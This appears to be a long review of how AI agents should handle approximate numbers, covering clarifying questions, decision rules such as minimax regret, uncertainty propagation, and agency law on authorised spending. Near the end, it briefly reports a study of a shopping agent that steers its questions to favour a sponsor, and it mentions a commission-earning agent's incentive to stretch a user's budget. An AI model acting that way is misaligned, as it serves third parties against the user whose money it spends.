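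Some information isn't worth asking for because the agent can look it up. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish this case from one where only the user has the answer. The agent may be unsure because there are forty similar shirts, or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" and left out the size. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model report both how confident it is in its next action and how incomplete the request seems. The model asks only when the request seems too incomplete. On household tasks, half of which left out something important, this method scored 73% higher than a single confidence score on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise. The method needs only a change to the prompt, so a developer can use it with almost any model.

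*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds looking things up as a separate option, and calls the choice between acting, asking and checking "uncertainty routing". In one example, a customer wants to move to a "later" flight. An agent that only asks questions finds out what "later" means, but then asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that only checks records finds the reservation and the available flights, but books the wrong flight because it never asks what "later" means.

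Their system has a language model suggest five interpretations of the user's goal and estimate what the agent should do next under each. It then splits the agent's uncertainty about its next action, measured as entropy, into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within an interpretation

Suppose two of the five interpretations of a laptop request clearly point to B and three clearly point to A. All the uncertainty comes from disagreement between interpretations, so the agent should ask the user. In the flight example, every interpretation is that the user wants a room for the night they land. The agent still doesn't know whether that is Tuesday or Wednesday, so all the uncertainty is within the interpretation, and the agent should check the airline's record. If there is little uncertainty of either kind, the agent goes ahead.

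This measure already includes the same-action test. If all five interpretations lead to the same laptop, there is no disagreement about what to do, and the agent has no reason to ask. But the measure doesn't account for the stakes. If just one interpretation in five points clearly to a different laptop, the disagreement is at least 0.5, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.25 for asking. The agent would then ask the user to clarify even if a mistake would cost $5 rather than $500.

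In 19,022 events from τ-bench, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that 89% of the missing information was about the outside world, such as the state of an order or an airline's rules, and 11% had to come from the user. The user's share is probably higher outside customer service, because shops and airlines record so much, whereas other tasks may depend on facts that no database contains, such as the most a person would pay for a laptop.

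With a small model as the agent, the system completed 28% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 17% for the agent alone, and took about a quarter fewer steps. It completed 25% without checking and 23% without asking. On the airline tasks, checking alone did as well as the full system. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system raised the completion rate from 37% to 48%.

The system deals with doubts about the user's goal before it looks anything up, because the goal can determine which facts matter. With approximate numbers, it is often better to look things up first. Reading laptop listings takes no effort from the user and may show that the limit doesn't matter. An agent should ask first only when a search would be slow or expensive, or when it can't tell what to search for.

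### How many questions to ask

Even a useful question may be one too many for a user who has already answered four. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using a program to limit how many questions agents could ask per task. They ran eight models on shopping and customer-service tasks, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Questions that the shop's or airline's rules required, such as identity checks, didn't count toward the limit.

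Each question added one unit to the measured burden on the user, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A language model scored both, counting a question as worth asking only if the task needed the answer, the conversation didn't already contain it, the agent couldn't look it up, and the user could supply it.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Points of task reward lost, out of 100 |
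|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 |

With no cap on questions, agents asked an average of 2.8 per task and earned about 49 points, only about 14 more than they earned without asking. A cap of one question kept about half of that gain, and a cap of three kept 80%. The caps kept 86% to 94% of the total reward, but that range overstates how well they worked because it includes the points agents earned without asking.

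Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%, much less than a cap did. The researchers also tried a filter they describe as based on the value of information, and it didn't reduce the burden at all. This is weaker evidence against REVOIR than it seems, because the filter was closer to the information-gain methods than to the laptop calculation. It compared the information a question would provide about the user's needs with a threshold.

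How many questions an agent should ask depends on how good it is at asking. In telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Using one plausible penalty for taking up the user's attention, Zhang and colleagues found that the three models best at asking did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

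An agent can also review each question before sending it. In one version, the model checked its draft against a record of everything the user had said and what the agent had looked up, then sent, replaced or dropped the question. This reduced the burden by a further 13% and lowered reward by less than one point. The model dropped 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without that record, it dropped good and bad questions alike.

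In the shopping tasks, even with the record, the model doing the review sometimes treated options listed on a product page as if the user had chosen them. A similar agent might see several laptops at $1,100 and conclude that the user is willing to pay $1,100. The researchers reduced this problem on three models by requiring a specific reason, based on the record, for every question the model dropped.

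The same shopping tasks suggest that low caps can be risky. Users had about seven unstated requirements on average, often including a price limit, and agents that could ask freely discovered only 31% of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missed requirements were a bigger problem in those tasks than unnecessary questions.

The simulated users probably made questions look more valuable than they would be with talkative people. One version of the review, with GPT-6-Astra and a one-question cap, gained 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lost 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. An agent could base how readily it asks on how much the user volunteers, since someone who has described their budget at length has probably already answered the question.

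### Wording the question

Long questions seem to bother people less than pointless ones. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. The conversation with the less worthwhile questions was more tiring in 74% of their judgments, excluding ties. The one with more words in its questions was more tiring in 57%, not far from chance. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, so they may have underestimated how annoying a long question is to someone in a hurry. Still, an agent can probably add a sentence explaining why the answer matters without annoying the user much.

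For a laptop at "about $1,000", the agent could word its question in at least three ways.

An agent shopping for a laptop on an approximate budget could ask the user, "What's the most you'd pay, including tax?" The answer applies to every laptop, so it's still useful if the agent's first choice sells out. But the user may reply "about $1,100", which is another approximate number and doesn't settle whether a laptop at $1,120 is acceptable.

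The agent could offer two options: "The best match under $1,000 is $980. For $1,120 you'd get a sharper screen and twice the storage. Would you rather have that one?" This is easier to answer, because the user can compare two laptops without having thought about their limit. The answer also shows whether the screen matters to them. But it settles only that choice, so the agent may have to ask again if both laptops sell out. An agent that always mentions a more expensive option can also start to seem like a pushy salesperson.

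The agent could instead ask for a range: "What's the least and the most you'd expect to spend?" This is more useful when the user's number is a target than when it's a limit, because the agent learns what price would be too low. A range should also be easier for the agent to follow, since agents in ComboShoppingBench satisfied explicit ranges far more often than budgets worded as "around" an amount.

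People seem able to answer with ranges, though better for some kinds of question than others. In *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020), people answered survey questions by drawing an ellipse whose ends marked a range on a scale. The ranges widened when the correct answer covered more values, when people had less information and when the question was less clear. They were well calibrated when the answer was a spread of values, such as the numbers on the faces of a die, but too narrow when there was a single answer that people didn't know.

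An agent can therefore put more trust in "I'd be happy with anything from $900 to $1,150" than in "there'll be 40 to 50 guests". The first range covers prices the user would accept, while the second is a guess at a single number that nobody knows yet. This is an inference from survey questions that people answered by drawing an ellipse, which isn't the same as typing two numbers into a chat. The agent could also word its questions differently for the two cases, asking "Which prices would be fine?" to get a set of acceptable values and "How many guests could there be at most?" to encourage the user to think about surprises.

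Agents should avoid vague questions. A user asked "How flexible is your budget?" may answer "fairly flexible", which doesn't tell the agent whether to buy the $1,120 laptop. Li, Wu and Meng found that models often ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. An agent can also ask too much at once. If it asks about price, screen size and delivery date in one message, the user may answer only the last part.

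### When the user has no figure to give

Some users can't state a limit because they haven't decided on one. If the agent presses for a number, they will probably give one, but it may not predict what they would accept. In the laptop example, the question is worth 24 points only if the answer is always right. Suppose users correctly say whether they can go to $1,120 only 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A "yes" then raises the chance that B is suitable only to 73%, barely above the 70% it needs to beat A. That reduces the question's value to 2.4 points, which may well be too little to justify asking it.

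The agent may do better to ask a question the user can answer reliably, such as which of two laptops they prefer. The user may also know a related fact, such as what they paid for their last laptop or the balance on their card, which at least shows what price would make the payment fail.

A host who says "about 40 people" may not know the exact number yet because they are waiting for replies. In that case, the agent will learn more by asking how many people they invited, how many have accepted and when the rest will reply than by asking for an exact number. If the remaining replies are due on Friday and the restaurant needs a number by Monday, the agent can wait.

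A range also lets people show how little they know. Ellerby and colleagues point out that someone who marks the middle of an ordinary scale may be neutral or have no idea, but someone with no idea can draw an ellipse across the whole scale. Similarly, if a user says anything from $600 to $1,800 might be fine for a laptop, asking for a more exact limit probably won't help. The agent can instead show a few laptops at different prices, or choose one that's acceptable across the range.

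### OpenAI's rules on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model that can't tell what the user means should give an answer that works for several interpretations, or make a safe guess. It should state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should also assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions.

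For a laptop search, the agent could show the $980 model, mention the one at $1,120 and say that it treated $1,000 as a rough limit. The user can correct the assumption without answering a question. REVOIR favors a similar approach when corrections take little effort.

The rules call for more caution when a mistake would be hard to undo. An agent that is unsure of the user's goals should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. If the user may have mistyped or misremembered something, the agent should lean towards asking for confirmation before it does anything with serious consequences. This applies both to the user who asks for a laptop "for about $100" and may have left out a zero, and to the user who is 90% sure of their flight date.

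One of OpenAI's examples shows how to combine several doubts into one question. A user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London but gives no budget. The assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel and a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether they are right. The user has to read only one message and can change any item. But a user who skims the list may approve the $4,000 budget without thinking about it. OpenAI recognises the related danger that constant requests to confirm trivial actions can teach users to approve everything automatically.

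OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the spec about using conversations, memories and other context to work out a user's intentions and preferences. An agent that remembers a user's last three purchases may then have less need to ask about their spending limit, though an old purchase can be a poor guide to what they can afford now.

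Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The $1,120 laptop could be a difficult case, because a question about it might be trivial or might prevent a costly mistake, depending on how likely the user is to have the money and how easily they could return the laptop.

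## Choosing an action that holds up across the range

Sometimes an agent has to act without clarifying a number, because the user is asleep when a deadline passes or the question isn't worth the interruption. Suppose a host asks an agent to order lunch for "about 40 people". The plausible range is 34 to 46, and the agent has to choose one number of meals. Each missing meal costs the host $30, because someone has to fetch a late replacement, and each spare meal wastes $10.

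### Three rules for one lunch order

The most familiar rule is to choose the order with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost across the possible headcounts, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent has no probabilities, a simple guess is a symmetric triangular distribution, which rises steadily from zero at 34 to a peak at 40 and falls back to zero at 46. One more meal saves $30 if somebody eats it and wastes $10 if nobody does, so it is worth ordering if the chance that somebody will eat it is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. With the triangular distribution, that chance falls to 25% at about 42 meals.

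The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities: choose the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. The choice depends on what the agent counts as the result. Suppose meals cost $10 each and the host values feeding a guest at $40, so each missing meal leaves the host $30 worse off. If the agent counts the value of the meals eaten minus the caterer's bill, the worst case for any order above 34 is a turnout of 34. Ordering 34 meals guarantees a result of $1,020, while ordering 43 guarantees only $930, so the agent orders 34, which leaves twelve guests without lunch if 46 come.

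*Robust Newsvendor Competition* (Jiang, Netessine and Savin, 2007) reaches the same result for shops that know only the lowest and highest possible demand. Under the worst-case rule, each shop stocks just enough to meet the lowest demand, which the paper describes as too conservative.

The agent could instead add up the caterer's bill and $40 for each guest without lunch, and try to keep that total low. Now the worst case is a turnout of 46, and the same rule leads it to order 46 meals. The host's preferences haven't changed, because the two ways of counting differ only by $40 for each person who turns up, and the size of the order doesn't affect how many do.

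Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, avoids this problem. Regret is the shortfall between the action taken and the best action had the true number been known. If the agent orders 43 meals and 46 people come, the regret is 3 × $30, or $90. If only 34 come, it is 9 × $10, which is also $90. Any other order has a larger regret at one end of the range, so 43 is the order with the smallest maximum regret. In general,

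order = (spare cost × low end + missing cost × high end) / (spare cost + missing cost)

which here is (10 × 34 + 30 × 46) / 40 = 43. Jiang and colleagues give the same weighted average for a shop without competitors.

Regret counts only losses that a better choice could have avoided. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out which missing facts matter to a planning agent. In one task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. The best possible profit is $3,250 at the recorded price of glucose syrup and $2,800 at the true price, but the same blend is best at both prices, so not knowing the true price causes no regret.

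The table compares five possible lunch orders. It treats the headcount as a continuous quantity, so the expected costs are approximate.

| Meals ordered | Expected cost | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | $180 | $360 |
| 40 | $40 | $180 |
| 42 | $32 | $120 |
| 43 | $35 | $90 |
| 46 | $60 | $120 |

### Why the best order isn't 40

Both the expected-cost rule and minimax regret put the order above 40 because a missing meal costs more than a spare one. If each cost $20, both rules would give 40, even if the range ran from 28 to 52. A wide range doesn't move the answer away from the stated number by itself, but it makes the shift larger when the costs are unequal. At $30 for a missing meal and $10 for a spare, minimax regret gives 43 for the original range and 46 for the wider one. If those costs were swapped, it would give 37 for the original range.

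The choice between the two rules matters less. Ordering 43 instead of 42 raises the expected cost by about $3, while ordering exactly 40 raises it by about $8. An agent with limited time should therefore consider which mistake is worse before it refines the range. It needs only a rough ratio of the two costs. It should also consider whether the host has already allowed for latecomers. A host who expects 37 people may say "about 40" to be safe, and an agent that then orders 43 adds a second margin.

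Language models tend to respond too weakly to unequal costs. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), models chose how many units to stock of a product that sold for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 when the product cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9. GPT-4 ordered 182 on average in the first case and 175 in the second, lowering its order by only 7 instead of 150. People in an earlier experiment ordered 177 and 134. The models in the study are old now, but a newer model had a similar problem.

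*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,320 simulated stock-keeping problems. The model had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as keeping an unsold item for one more period, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. With a standard ordering formula, the share of periods with leftover stock rose more, from 47% to 60%. When the model supplied the forecast and the formula set the order, it rose from 59% to 69%.

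That combination also earned the most when delivery times were fixed. When deliveries could be late or never arrive, letting the model place the order worked better, because the formula assumed that every order would arrive on time. A single lunch order is closer to the fixed-delivery case. The model can estimate the range and the two costs, and ordinary code can compute the weighted average. Recent models can also write more elaborate rules. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* describes an inventory policy by GPT-5.6 Sol that sets a target stock level, caps each order and adjusts for how uncertain the remaining stock is. So models may be weaker at choosing a number directly than at working out how to choose one.

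### Good enough over the widest range

A host may not care about finding the cheapest order as long as the lunch goes reasonably well. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, defend a rule for such cases called robust satisficing. The decision maker first decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that stays good enough even if the estimates are badly wrong.

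Their main example is a student choosing a college. The student could score each college on its biology department, social life and so on, and attach probabilities to the scores. But the student has little basis for those probabilities, and may care about different things in two years. Schwartz and colleagues suggest the student ask how wrong the estimates could be before each college stopped being satisfactory, and choose the college with the most room for error.

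Suppose the lunch host can accept a loss of up to $60 from missing and spare meals. An order of 42 stays within that limit for any turnout from 36 to 44, which is four people either side of the stated 40. An order of 40 stays within it from 34 to 42, which is only two people above 40, so the agent should order 42. If the host can accept a loss of $90, the best order is 43, which stays within the limit from 34 to 46. Minimax regret gives the same answer, because $90 is the lowest limit that the agent can guarantee over the whole range.

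*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the worry that robust satisficing, which is meant to do without probabilities, seems sensible only because people implicitly assume some outcomes are more likely than others. The lunch example shows how this could happen. With a standard of $60, every order is good enough across an equally wide range of turnouts. The range is 36 to 44 for 42 meals and 44 to 52 for 50 meals. The agent prefers 42 because it measures room for error from 40, and the obvious reason to start there is that turnouts near 40 are more likely.

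A defender of the rule can reply that "near 40 is likelier" is a much weaker claim than a full triangular distribution. That seems right, and it makes the rule useful when the user has a clear standard and the agent has little else to go on. The rule is less useful for the lunch, where the agent can reasonably estimate the probabilities and how bad each mistake would be.

### What can go wrong with each rule

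The minimax regret answer depends heavily on where the range ends. If the agent raises the top of the range from 46 people to 50, the order rises from 43 to 46. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* finds the same dependence in a more complex stocking problem, where the largest regret comes from demand at one end of the range. This is awkward for approximate numbers, because "about 40" has no sharp boundary and survey results differ on where people place it.

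The order that minimizes expected cost is much less sensitive to the ends of the range. If the agent keeps the triangular distribution but adds a 5% chance that 50 people will come, the best order rises from 41.8 to 42.1, and both round to 42 meals.

Rules that ignore probabilities can also make an agent too cautious. In the earlier hotel example, paying $20 extra for a refundable room avoids a possible loss of $150. Under the worst-case rule, the agent pays the $20 even if the chance of a wrong date is only 1%, which makes the expected loss $1.50. Minimax regret leads to the same booking, because the regret is at most $20 for the refundable room but can reach $130 for the non-refundable one. Neither rule uses the probability a user provides by saying "I'm 90% sure."

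Of those two rules, minimax regret at least gives the agent a reason to take evidence into account. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) considers someone who doesn't know how reliable their data are. The worst possibility is that the data are worthless, so under the worst-case rule the person ignores them. Under minimax regret, the person also has to consider how much they would lose by ignoring data that turned out to be reliable.

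The main objection to expected cost is that somebody has to guess the distribution, since "about 40 people" doesn't imply a triangular one. If every turnout from 34 to 46 were equally likely, the order with the lowest expected cost would be 43, the same as under minimax regret. But a wrong guess would do little harm here, because ordering 42 when those turnouts are equally likely has an expected cost of about $47 instead of $45. An agent can check this by trying two or three plausible distributions and seeing whether the order changes much.

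An agent that knows something about the distribution, but not its exact shape, can also use that partial knowledge. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* calculates the order quantities that minimize the maximum regret when the planner knows, for example, the average demand or that demand is symmetric.

Expected cost is the best rule when the agent has relevant records, such as the turnout at the host's last ten lunches, or when it makes many similar decisions whose errors can average out. Minimax regret is a reasonable default when the agent trusts its range but doesn't know which values are likely. The worst-case rule suits results the user couldn't recover from. Someone who asks for enough insulin for a trip of "about ten days" should get enough for the longest plausible trip, since the price of a few spare doses hardly matters.

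### Combining several approximate numbers

Plans often depend on more than one approximate number. Suppose a user is planning a dinner for about 40 people at about $25 each, and both figures could be off by 15% either way. The simplest way to combine them is interval arithmetic, which multiplies the low ends together and the high ends together:

- 34 people × $21.25 = $722.50
- 46 people × $28.75 = $1,322.50

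The total could therefore be about 28% below $1,000 or 32% above it, even though neither figure is off by more than 15%. The total would reach either extreme only if both figures were off by the full 15% in the same direction.

If the errors are independent, that is unlikely. Suppose each figure has a triangular distribution over its range. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is then 15%/√6, or about 6.1%, for each figure. For the product it is roughly

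√(6.1² + 6.1²) ≈ 8.7%

or $87. About 95% of the time, the total will be between $840 and $1,175.

The difference grows as the agent adds more figures. Ten items at about $100 each, all within 15%, cost a total of between $850 and $1,150 by interval arithmetic. If the errors are independent, the total will be within about $38 of $1,000 about 95% of the time, because items that cost more than expected tend to offset items that cost less.

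Independence is often a bad assumption, though. A host who is optimistic about the price may be optimistic about the headcount too. If both figures for the dinner are always off by the same percentage, the chance that the total exceeds $1,200 is about 7%, compared with 1% if the errors are independent. Errors can also offset each other, for instance when a restaurant charges less per head for a larger group. An agent should therefore consider what could make both figures wrong at once.

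Interval arithmetic is right when the total must not exceed some amount, such as the balance on a card, or when the agent can't tell whether the errors are linked. The narrower spread is better for an ordinary estimate, if the figures come from separate sources and the user can accept an occasional overrun. If an agent reports $722.50 to $1,322.50 as the likely cost of dinner, the user may well reject a plan that would almost certainly have fit the budget.

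The agent should also keep the range when it makes the next decision. A room that holds 42 seems big enough for "about 40 people", but with the triangular distribution there is a 22% chance that it will be too small. *YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) describes a planning system that keeps the range in this way. A language model turns a written description into numbers and marks each one as given, assumed or taken from a benchmark. The system attaches a spread to the uncertain numbers and passes the whole spread from one stage of the plan to the next. In one test, a plan that passed on single numbers seemed to meet a minimum requirement, but the version that passed on the spread showed a 60% chance of missing it.

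How much this helps depends on how wrong the single numbers are. In a simulation where Mishra deliberately gave the planner wrong assumptions, the robust plan cut average regret by more than 90% compared with a plan based on single numbers. On a public dataset of 41,188 real marketing decisions, it did only 4% better.

### Actions that leave room for correction

A more flexible option is often better than the best fixed number. Suppose the caterer accepts extra meals until the day before the lunch for $5 more each, and the host will have a firm count by then. Each meal under-ordered today then costs $5 instead of $30, while a spare meal still wastes $10. Minimax regret gives a first order of 38, below the stated number, and the expected cost falls from $32 to about $14. If the host can change the order in either direction for $5 a meal, ordering 40 today costs $10 on average and never more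 than $30. Asking the caterer about changes saves far more than choosing carefully between 42 and 43.

An agent that orders in stages has to remember what it has already ordered. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) tested four models in a simulated supply chain whose port might close. Three of them overreacted to the warning, and none of the chains gained from it on average, even when the port did close. The chain run by Sonnet agents lost the most, and those agents took account of at most 27% of the stock already on its way. An agent with the same weakness might order 38 meals on Monday and 44 more on Thursday.

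A refundable booking works similarly. For the dinner, the agent could reserve a table for 46 if the restaurant allows free reductions until Friday, and schedule a headcount check for Thursday.

When the user will make the final choice, an agent can cover the range with a short list. In the earlier laptop example, showing only A risks a regret of 60 points if the user could have afforded B, and showing only B risks 140 if they couldn't. Showing both reduces the regret to zero, as long as the user picks the one that suits them. Three laptops at almost the same price would protect much less, because they would all be wrong for the same users.

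A short list of good options also works well as a question to the user. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, study programs that show the user several products and learn from the choice. They prove that, at least when the program looks only one question ahead, the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. The program therefore doesn't have to compromise between showing the products the user is most likely to want and showing those that would reveal most about their preferences. The result holds for both expected value and minimax regret.

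An agent can also use regret to decide when it has learned enough. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that keeps an upper and a lower bound on how much the user values each feature of a product. The program finds the product with the smallest maximum regret and recommends it if that regret is acceptable. Otherwise it asks a question that narrows one of the bounds and tries again. Asking about the feature with the widest gap between bounds guaranteed steady progress, but in practice the program needed fewer questions when it concentrated on features relevant to its current best choice.

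This method doesn't require the 40% estimate that the agent needed earlier to calculate the value of information. But the agent would ask about laptop B even if there were only a 1% chance that the user could afford it, because the possible regret would still be 60 points. The guarantee also applies only to the products the program compared, since a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). If laptop A sells out, the agent has to repeat the calculation.

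*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) applies a similar test to a simulated shopping agent that may favour a sponsor. After the user answers one question, the agent's choice passes if its maximum regret is at most 0.05. In 40 test cases, choices passed 34 times after a neutral question and 16 times after a question chosen to serve the sponsor. When a choice failed, the agent also asked a neutral question, and the results were then as good as, but no better than, those from asking the neutral question at the start.

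If the agent has to commit to one action, it can still state its assumption so that the user can correct it. How it words the assumption matters, because people often object without explaining why. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play a manager who knew facts that the planning agent lacked, such as that one driver had to be back by ten o'clock. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. The participants were reading the facts from notes, so managers who know their own business might explain more, or might assume that the agent already has the facts.

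Corrections did help the agents in that study. GPT-6.1 Sol's average score improved from 0.60 to 0.42 after up to two revisions, on a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan that can't be carried out. But if an agent says only "I've ordered lunch", the host may reply "that's not enough", which doesn't tell the agent how many meals to add. It would be better to write, "I've ordered 43 meals, assuming that no more than 43 people will come. If it could be more, tell me the highest number by noon on Thursday and I'll add meals." The host can then correct the order with a single number while the caterer still accepts changes. Whether the agent could order 43 meals for a host who said 40 depends on what the host had authorised.

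## Keeping within what the user authorised

When an agent spends someone's money, it has to separate what the user would probably like from what the user has permitted. The host who asked for lunch for "about 40 people" might be glad of 43 meals without having given the agent permission to order them. A user who asked it to buy a laptop for "about $1,000" might be delighted with one at $1,090, but might also not have realised that the agent could spend that much.

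Permission affects who pays for a mistake. If the agent had permission, a disappointed user has bought a laptop they don't like. If it didn't, the user may be able to refuse the purchase, and the shop, the payment company or the agent's provider may have to absorb the loss. A user who likes the $1,090 laptop can approve the purchase afterwards, but the agent can't count on that.

An agent may need to ask the user even when the answer is unlikely to improve its choice. For example, an agent that is 90% sure the user can afford a $1,120 laptop may gain little by asking, but that confidence doesn't entitle it to spend the user's money.

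### Fixing the meaning of "about" in advance

International trade already has a rule for approximate numbers. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who hands over documents showing that it has shipped the right goods. The bank's staff have to decide from the documents alone whether 1,080 tonnes satisfies an order for "about 1,000". Article 30 of the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600, says that "about" or "approximately" allows up to 10% more or less than the amount, quantity or unit price it refers to.

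The tolerance applies only to the figure next to "about". Suppose a letter of credit for $100,000 covers "about 1,000 tonnes" of sugar at $100 a tonne. The seller may ship 1,100 tonnes, worth $110,000, but the bank still doesn't have to pay more than $100,000. To cover the extra sugar, the credit would need "about" before the $100,000 as well.

Other tolerances apply when the credit uses neither word.

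| Wording in the credit | What UCP 600 allows |
|---|---|
| "About 1,000 tonnes" | 900 to 1,100 tonnes |
| "1,000 tonnes" | 950 to 1,050 tonnes, if the total claimed stays within the credit |
| "1,000 laptops" | No 5% tolerance, because the goods are individual items |
| "About $100,000" | $90,000 to $110,000 |
| "$100,000" | Down to $95,000, normally if the seller ships the full quantity at the full unit price |
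| "On or about 15 June" | 10 to 20 June |

Without "about", then, the amount of the credit works as a limit. The seller may claim slightly less than $100,000 but never more.

Article 3 defines "on or about" a date as the eleven-day window from five calendar days before it to five days after, including both ends. That window is reasonable for a cargo ship but would be useless for a hotel booking. The same article defines the "beginning" of a month as the 1st to the 10th, but under it banks should generally disregard "prompt" and "as soon as possible".

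These figures are conventions that the ICC set without measuring what people mean. In its 1983 revision, the ICC raised the tolerance for quantities from 3% to 5%, although merchants were presumably using numbers no more loosely than before.

A contract can also specify who may use the tolerance. In the House of Lords case *T. D. Bailey, Son & Co. v. Ross T. Smyth & Co* (1940), a standard contract for American corn let the seller ship up to 5% more or less than the agreed quantity, with any difference beyond 2% settled at the market price on the date of the shipping document. Without such a pricing rule, a seller whose corn had risen in price could ship the smallest quantity allowed and sell the rest elsewhere for more. A shopping agent whose provider earns commission has a similar incentive to treat "about $1,000" as $1,130. The agent should use any leeway in "about" to benefit the user.

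### Judging the agent's interpretation afterwards

Most orders don't come with rules like these, so courts have had to decide whether an agent's interpretation of an order was acceptable. The leading English case is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to agents in Mauritius asking them to buy and ship 500 tons of sugar within a price limit covering cost, freight and insurance. He added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents shipped about 400 tons, and Livingston refused it.

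Livingston's order didn't make clear whether all the sugar had to travel in one ship. If it did, 400 tons was too little, since it fell outside the range of 450 to 550. If the agents could use several ships, the 400 tons could have been the first part of the order. The House of Lords overturned the lower court's decision and held that the agents had carried out the order properly.

Lawyers take a general rule from the case. When an instruction can fairly mean more than one thing, and the agent acts in good faith on one of those meanings, the principal (the person the agent acts for) can't reject the result by saying they meant another. A New York court repeated the rule in *Kinnear v. Powell* in 1893.

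The rule protects agents who misread an unclear order, but not those who ignore a clear one. In an 1880 South African case, sellers of meal told their brokers to sell no more than 1,000 sacks, for at least 27 shillings each. The brokers sold 1,500 sacks at 26 shillings and sixpence, and the court let the sellers refuse the deal. The price was less than 2% too low, but the brokers had also sold 50% too many sacks, so the case doesn't show whether the sellers could have refused over the price alone.

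Clear instructions can also require an agent to act. In 1830 the Privy Council held that an agent who had undertaken to sell stock when its price reached 85 or over had to sell at 85 and couldn't wait for a higher price. Similarly, if a user says "buy it when it drops to $1,000 or less", the agent should buy at $1,000 rather than wait for the price to fall to $950.

American law puts more weight on what the agent knew. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the American Law Institute's influential summary of that law, and Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints its rule on authority. An agent may do what the principal's words and conduct specify or imply, and anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it must use that meaning. Otherwise it should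 understand the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context.

If a user has already rejected a $1,050 laptop as too far over "about $1,000", an agent that remembers this can't rely on surveys of other shoppers to interpret that phrase. The rule on incidental acts helps determine which extra charges the agent may accept. In the casebook's example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. Standard delivery for a laptop seems comparable if there is no other way to get it, but a three-year warranty doesn't.

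An agent has to interpret instructions reasonably as well as honestly, and sometimes that means asking for clarification. The UK Supreme Court restated this in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a case about a bank customer whom fraudsters had tricked into sending them £700,000. The judgment quotes the judge Robert Goff, who wrote in 1983 that an agent who receives an obviously ambiguous instruction may need to have it clarified, "if time permits", before acting. He thought this was especially true because modern communications made it easy.

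The judgment also describes a case from the 1920s in which a customer telegraphed a bank to stop a cheque. The telegram gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have noticed a possible mistake and asked. The House of Lords disagreed on those facts but didn't question the bank's duty to take care.

If a user asks for a hotel on Tuesday but the airline's confirmation shows the flight on Wednesday, the agent should point out the mismatch and ask before booking either night, unless the deadline is very close.

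### From merchants to shoppers

These rules don't bind computer programs directly. The Restatement's official commentary treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the program can't owe anyone a legal duty. The company behind it may owe duties under its contract with the user or under consumer law. Agency law is still a useful guide to how the program should behave, because it deals with people who spend others' money on incomplete instructions.

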